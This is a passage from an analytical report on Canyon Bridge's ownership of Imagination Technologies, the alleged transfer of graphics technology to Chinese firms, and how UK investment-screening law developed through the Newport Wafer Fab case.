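Canyon Bridge has kept its promise about the headquarters. Imagination was still based in Kings Langley in October 2026, according to *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026). Canyon Bridge still owned the company, having put it up for sale and then withdrawn it from sale because of "poor market conditions". Imagination said no sale was under active consideration.

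The jobs promise is harder to judge without a current UK headcount. Design and Reuse's *Imagination Technologies* (2020) links to an undated story headlined "Imagination to lay off 20% of staff". A cut of that size would be a sharp change from the stable workforce the owners advertised in 2020, but it would not necessarily break their promise, which allowed redundancies as long as most remaining employees were in the UK.

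The company's finances may now threaten those jobs more than any plan to relocate them. Revenue fell by 39.7 per cent in 2025 to $65.1 million, about a quarter below the 2019 level implied by the factsheet, mainly because a long-standing customer, thought to be Apple, had left. Ingham reported that Imagination did not have enough cash to meet the terms of its financing from Fortress, an American investment firm that gave it a $100 million convertible loan in 2024. Canyon Bridge put in another $37 million in 2026, which supports its claim to be a committed owner, and Imagination says that trading and its cash position have since improved. But a lender can usually exchange a convertible loan for shares, so the ownership on which the jobs promise depends could change without a sale.

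About 18 per cent of Imagination's revenue now comes from China and 31 per cent from the United States. In 2020 Bingham said that Chinese chip companies provided a very small part of revenue and that about 80 per cent came from the West. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that China has become more important to the company, as its investors had hoped. Imagination also lists export controls among the risks to its business, although Bingham had told MPs that they hardly affected it.

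The most serious allegation about the years since 2020 comes from UK-China Transparency, the research group that later sought the documents in Black's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*, the group accused Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to transfer key graphics technology to Moore Threads, Biren and InnoSilicon, Chinese companies that now compete with Imagination. The group also warned that China's government, military and secret services could use the technology, though this does not by itself establish that any of them has.

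Tom's Hardware reported that all three companies could be using an instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out, developed by Imagination. A shared instruction set would be as consistent with an ordinary licence as with a transfer. Evidence about source code and training, the middle steps in Black's account, would be stronger. Black told the Business and Trade Committee in 2026 that Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency had found people who took part in a "full transfer" of the technology and knowledge right after Black's removal. Black was no longer at the company by then, so he was relaying Dunning's findings rather than what he had seen himself. Bingham's May 2020 denial does not settle the matter either, because he gave it less than four weeks after dismissing Black.

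Even if the allegation is entirely true, such a transfer would not have broken any promise in the factsheet. The 2017 commitment to keep the UK as the driving force behind the technology comes closest to covering it. Training Chinese competitors might breach that commitment, depending on the exact terms Canyon Bridge agreed with Bradley, but Bingham gave MPs only a summary of those terms.

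## Was the government too passive about Chinese acquisitions?

Ministers had to rely on the owners' promises in 2020 because the government had apparently attached no binding conditions to the 2017 sale. The Foreign Affairs Committee complained that the government had let the purchase through without proper scrutiny, given companies only vague guidance on what counted as a security risk, and acted in April 2020 only after MPs and journalists had raised the alarm. Ministers could reply that the law gave them few grounds to intervene, that Britain benefits from foreign investment, and that Dowden did step in.

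### The Enterprise Act and the 2017 purchase

The Enterprise Act 2002 is mainly a competition law, and ministers could use it on national security grounds only if a deal met certain tests. Sharma and Raab (2020), then Business Secretary and Foreign Secretary, explained in *Inquiry into Foreign Asset Stripping and Control of UK Technology Companies* that the target needed a UK turnover above £70 million, or the merger had to raise a share of UK supply to 25 per cent or more. A separate route covered special cases such as some defence contractors.

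Imagination may well have failed both the turnover test and the share-of-supply test. Only sales to customers in the UK counted towards turnover, and even worldwide, its customers other than Apple had brought in only about £60 million in the year to April 2016. Canyon Bridge had no known graphics business in Britain, so the purchase would not have increased anyone's share of supply. Tugendhat asked Dowden in April 2020 whether Imagination met the tests. If it did not, press reports that Theresa May "approved" the sale may mean only that her government looked at it and did not try to stop it.

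The weakness of the law only partly excuses the government. Trump had just blocked an acquisition by the same buyer, Canyon Bridge, in the United States. Black told the Business and Trade Committee in 2026 that, as he understood it, the Americans had communicated their concerns well, though he did not know whether Britain had understood them. There was some scrutiny, since Canyon Bridge talked to the government at length in 2017, according to Bingham. But Black said that when he asked about Chinese influence before joining Imagination, the main reassurance he got was that the British government had vetted the owners. If so, he was being reassured by a check that had little legal force.

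In 2018, after the sale, ministers cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for three sectors, including computing hardware. In 2020 they added artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials. Neither change applied to earlier deals. Sharma and Raab argued that reopening decisions already approved under the Act would create too much uncertainty for business.

### Could new directors have reopened the case?

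The Act normally gave the authorities only four months after a completed deal became public to refer it for a full investigation, so by April 2020 ministers needed a new change of control to act on. Sharma and Raab wrote that gaining "material influence" over a business could count as one, and that the Act covered control acquired in stages. Ministers could have argued that four board seats would give China Reform a new degree of control, and that the lower 2018 thresholds applied because the change was happening in 2020. The owners dropped the nominees, so nobody tested the argument.

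Even after taking legal advice, Bingham did not know whether he would have had to report the new directors to the government. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that there was "no clear bright line". This supports the complaint that the guidance was vague, although the law was also part of the problem. The Enterprise Act did not require companies to report mergers, so any duty to report new directors probably came from commitments the owners had made to ministers.

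Dowden appears to have relied on pressure rather than formal power. Royston Smith asked whether the result showed that existing powers worked. Yassaie welcomed the government's intervention but was concerned that the chief executive and two others who had objected were not at the company. Ministers had helped keep four people off the board but had not protected the managers who raised the problem.

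### What the witnesses proposed

Yassaie called the UK's controls "lax". He had looked at part of the Enterprise Act and found plenty of legal process but nothing that dealt with how complicated technology is. He suggested judging a technology by four things:

- how many different products depend on it;
- what else someone could use it for, now or later;
- how few teams in the world could build it;
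- who would control it after a sale, and what they would do with it.

He put Imagination and Arm, the British processor designer, among the few companies with very rare know-how. He did not want the government to protect every technology firm, or to go as far as CFIUS. When Kearns asked about powers to act after a takeover, he thought that about six months would be reasonable.

Imagination would probably have qualified for closer scrutiny under these tests. But ministers could not have used them to decide what to do next, because the dispute was about the buyer, and Yassaie said he could not judge which buyers were hostile.

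Black proposed scoring risk by how likely foreign control was to cause a problem, how much it could harm the UK economy, and how much it could harm the security of the UK and its Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Officials would update the score as evidence came in and focus on the worst cases. They could then insist on a majority of independent directors or limit foreign ownership. He thought monitoring would itself discourage bad behaviour.

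This would have suited Imagination, because the main warning signs there appeared after the sale. Its weak point is Black's suggestion that companies could largely verify themselves, since an owner with something to hide is the least likely to report it.

Greg Clark asked whether founders would still start companies in the UK, and investors still fund them, if tighter rules meant that a company like Arm could be sold only to a British buyer. Yassaie accepted the point. He had regretted the sale of Arm to SoftBank of Japan for industrial rather than security reasons. He proposed building up British sources of funding and demand, with a sovereign fund for start-ups and the NHS as a customer.

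That would take years, and Imagination had needed a buyer in 2017. Tugendhat later raised the case of a company that might collapse if ministers blocked its sale to the only prospective buyer, a foreign one. Sharma and Raab replied that allowing a sale with conditions can be better for national security. This is a good argument against an outright ban in 2017, but it makes the apparent lack of binding conditions harder to defend.

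### The 2021 Act and the committee's first report

Two days after Sharma and Raab wrote their letter, the government introduced the bill that became the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act took full effect on 4 January 2022 and made four main changes:

- Ministers can intervene whatever the target's turnover or market share.
- Buyers in listed sensitive sectors must notify the government and get clearance before they complete a deal.
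- Ministers can "call in" other deals for review, generally up to five years after completion.
- They can also review purchases of assets, including intellectual property.

Akin Gump's *Attempted Imagination Coup Triggers UK Push for More National Security Blocking Powers* had argued that the case might help the government win powers to block deals long after completion. Parliament granted such powers in the Act, but they cover only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, so they do not apply to Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination three years earlier.

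A new attempt to take over the board, by contrast, could trigger a review even without a purchase of shares, if it gave China Reform material influence over the company's policy. Ministers would have a stronger case on Bingham's view that China Reform had no influence before, because four new directors would clearly have given it some. There would be less of a change to review if China Reform already controlled the company, as Tugendhat suspected.

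The committee published its first report, on the bill, in January 2021. It asked the government to say as clearly as possible what might count as a national security risk, and to distinguish such risks from wider public or economic interests. Nadhim Zahawi, the business minister, refused to define national security because the threats would change, according to the government's reply in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Striking the balance* (2021). He also rejected an amendment Tugendhat proposed on the committee's behalf.

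Zahawi accepted that businesses needed clarity and promised a statement on how ministers would use the call-in power. They would consider the target, how the buyer gained control, and the buyer itself, which Yassaie's tests had left out. But this was still a list of factors, and a company in Bingham's position might again have to guess how ministers would apply them.

Zahawi also argued for openness, saying that only a small minority of investments posed a risk and that dealing with those would make Britain more attractive to investors. Labour's Chi Onwurah was less sure. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Bill (Third sitting)* (2020), she cited an official estimate of 1,830 notifications and asked how the rules would affect small companies looking for capital.

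### The July 2021 report and Newport Wafer Fab

The second report, *Sovereignty for sale*, grew out of the Imagination affair, according to Linklaters' *Sovereignty not for sale*. But no recommendation in either report named the company. By July 2021 the committee was more worried about Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales. It wrote that failing to review the factory's sale would show "an unrealistically optimistic understanding of the Chinese government's intentions".

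The government's answers, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Government response to the Committee’s Third Report* (2021), were mixed:

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Call in the Newport sale and impose safeguards | Noted; the National Security Adviser was reviewing the sale |
| Watch for unreported deals and for later changes to boards and ownership | Noted; agreed to monitor the market but did not mention boards |
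| Have the Foreign Office advise on foreign governments' intentions | Agreed |
| Draw 10 per cent of the Investment Security Unit's staff from the Foreign Office | Refused |
| Lead cooperation with allies on screening | Said this was already under way |
| Brief the chairs of three more committees privately at least twice a year | Declined; the business committee would oversee the unit |

The Investment Security Unit is the team of officials that examines deals under the Act. The recommendation on boards mattered most for cases like Imagination's, where proposed directors rather than a sale caused the alarm.

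Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by Wingtech of Shanghai, had also begun with board seats at Newport, placing two people on the factory's board in March 2021 before preparing to buy the whole company. In June Tugendhat urged the new Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, to reconsider his advice that the takeover would not trigger a review. He pointed out that South Korea and the United States were examining a Chinese bid for the chip maker MagnaChip, and that Italy had stopped Shenzhen Investment Holdings from buying control of LPE, a semiconductor company in Milan. One of the investors behind Canyon Bridge's fund had almost the same name as Shenzhen Investment Holdings and was probably the same company.

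Nexperia completed its purchase in July, for a reported £63 million. Ministers then sent conflicting signals. The Welsh Secretary said they were "satisfied" by security checks (ITV News, *MPs call for urgent review into Chinese takeover of Welsh microchip factory*, 2021), but Boris Johnson announced that the National Security Adviser, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, would review the sale. When Tugendhat asked about progress in December, Lovegrove replied only that the government was "considering the case" (Lovegrove and Tugendhat, *Newport Wafer Fab*, 2021).

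On 1 April 2022 Politico reported that Lovegrove had found too few concerns to block the deal. Both the government and Nexperia denied that anyone had approved it, according to Radio Free Asia's *Concerns grow over sale of UK's largest semiconductor plant to Chinese company*. Four days later the committee published its third report, on Newport. ITV News' *Concerns review into Chinese takeover of Newport firm* (2022) reported that MPs said the review had not begun, and Nation.Cymru reported that they asked why ministers had not used the new Act.

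In November 2022, Business Secretary Grant Shapps ordered Nexperia to sell most of the factory, according to IET's *Labour urges end to dither and delay over Newport Wafer Fab*. Tech Monitor reported that Nexperia was appealing. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd November 2022* (2022) records that after the order, Lord Lennie was still asking in the House of Lords whether Johnson's review had taken place.

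The Newport case supports much of the committee's criticism. The government took about 16 months to do roughly what the committee had recommended, and the Act was fully in force for the last ten of those months. But ministers did undo a completed sale, using a power they had lacked in Imagination's case.

### Black's warnings and the evidence of May 2026

In May 2026 Black finally told the Business and Trade Committee whom he had warned before the attempted board changes: his local MP, another MP known for a hard line on China, and GCHQ. He said that nothing happened, and that he then resigned to block the appointments because "they were not moving".

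Other accounts suggest that officials were at least aware of the problem. Linklaters wrote that the Foreign Office alerted the rest of the government to the affair. In April 2020 ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* cited a Sky News report that GCHQ and its cyber security arm were following events. This does not contradict Black, since officials can know about a problem and do nothing, and GCHQ had no power to stop a board meeting. By 6 April Dowden was telling Tugendhat's committee about the government's correspondence with Imagination, but it is unclear whether that correspondence began before the four chairs wrote to the Prime Minister on 3 April. Black gave no dates for his warnings, so the claim that ministers acted only after MPs did remains plausible but unproven.

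Black thought the main problem was a lack of political will. He called the new rules "quite good" but said that, in his experience with Imagination, follow-up was "pretty much non-existent". He wanted someone to be personally accountable for acting on warnings. Black had his own interest in the Newport case, because he had put together a £300 million fund to buy the factory.

Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said the government had received more than 1,000 notifications in the previous year. She said France attached conditions to almost half of its clearances, against 4 or 5 per cent in the UK, though she added that she might have the British figure wrong. The low British share could mean that ministers are too lenient, or that compulsory notification brings in many harmless deals. Doussin took it to reflect the government's view that those deals raised no security concern.

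At another hearing, two lawyers and a venture capital investor told MPs that the Act was well meant but too broad and created friction for small companies, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote. By contrast, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, said in November 2025 that Britain's defences against economic threats were "not fit for the future", WiredGov reported.

Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, a research group, told Byrne's committee that China provided only 0.1 per cent of foreign direct investment in the UK. If that is right, Britain could be much stricter with Chinese buyers without losing much investment, which weakens the case for openness to them. The figure may leave out money that comes through Hong Kong, which Goodman said the UK wrongly treats separately. He also criticised the five-year limit on reviewing past deals and preferred New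 Zealand's law, which has no such limit. He accepted, though, that undoing old investments would be very hard legally.

Some of the evidence also counts against Black's view that the rules are good enough. Doussin explained that the United States can treat sharing controlled technology with certain foreign nationals as an export even within the country, whereas British rules would not necessarily apply. Black himself described how export controls could be avoided if one company licensed a graphics design for consumer products and another helped the customer adapt it for military use. Each transaction could be legal on its own. More determined officials could look for such arrangements, but they would still need a law that let them judge the two transactions together.
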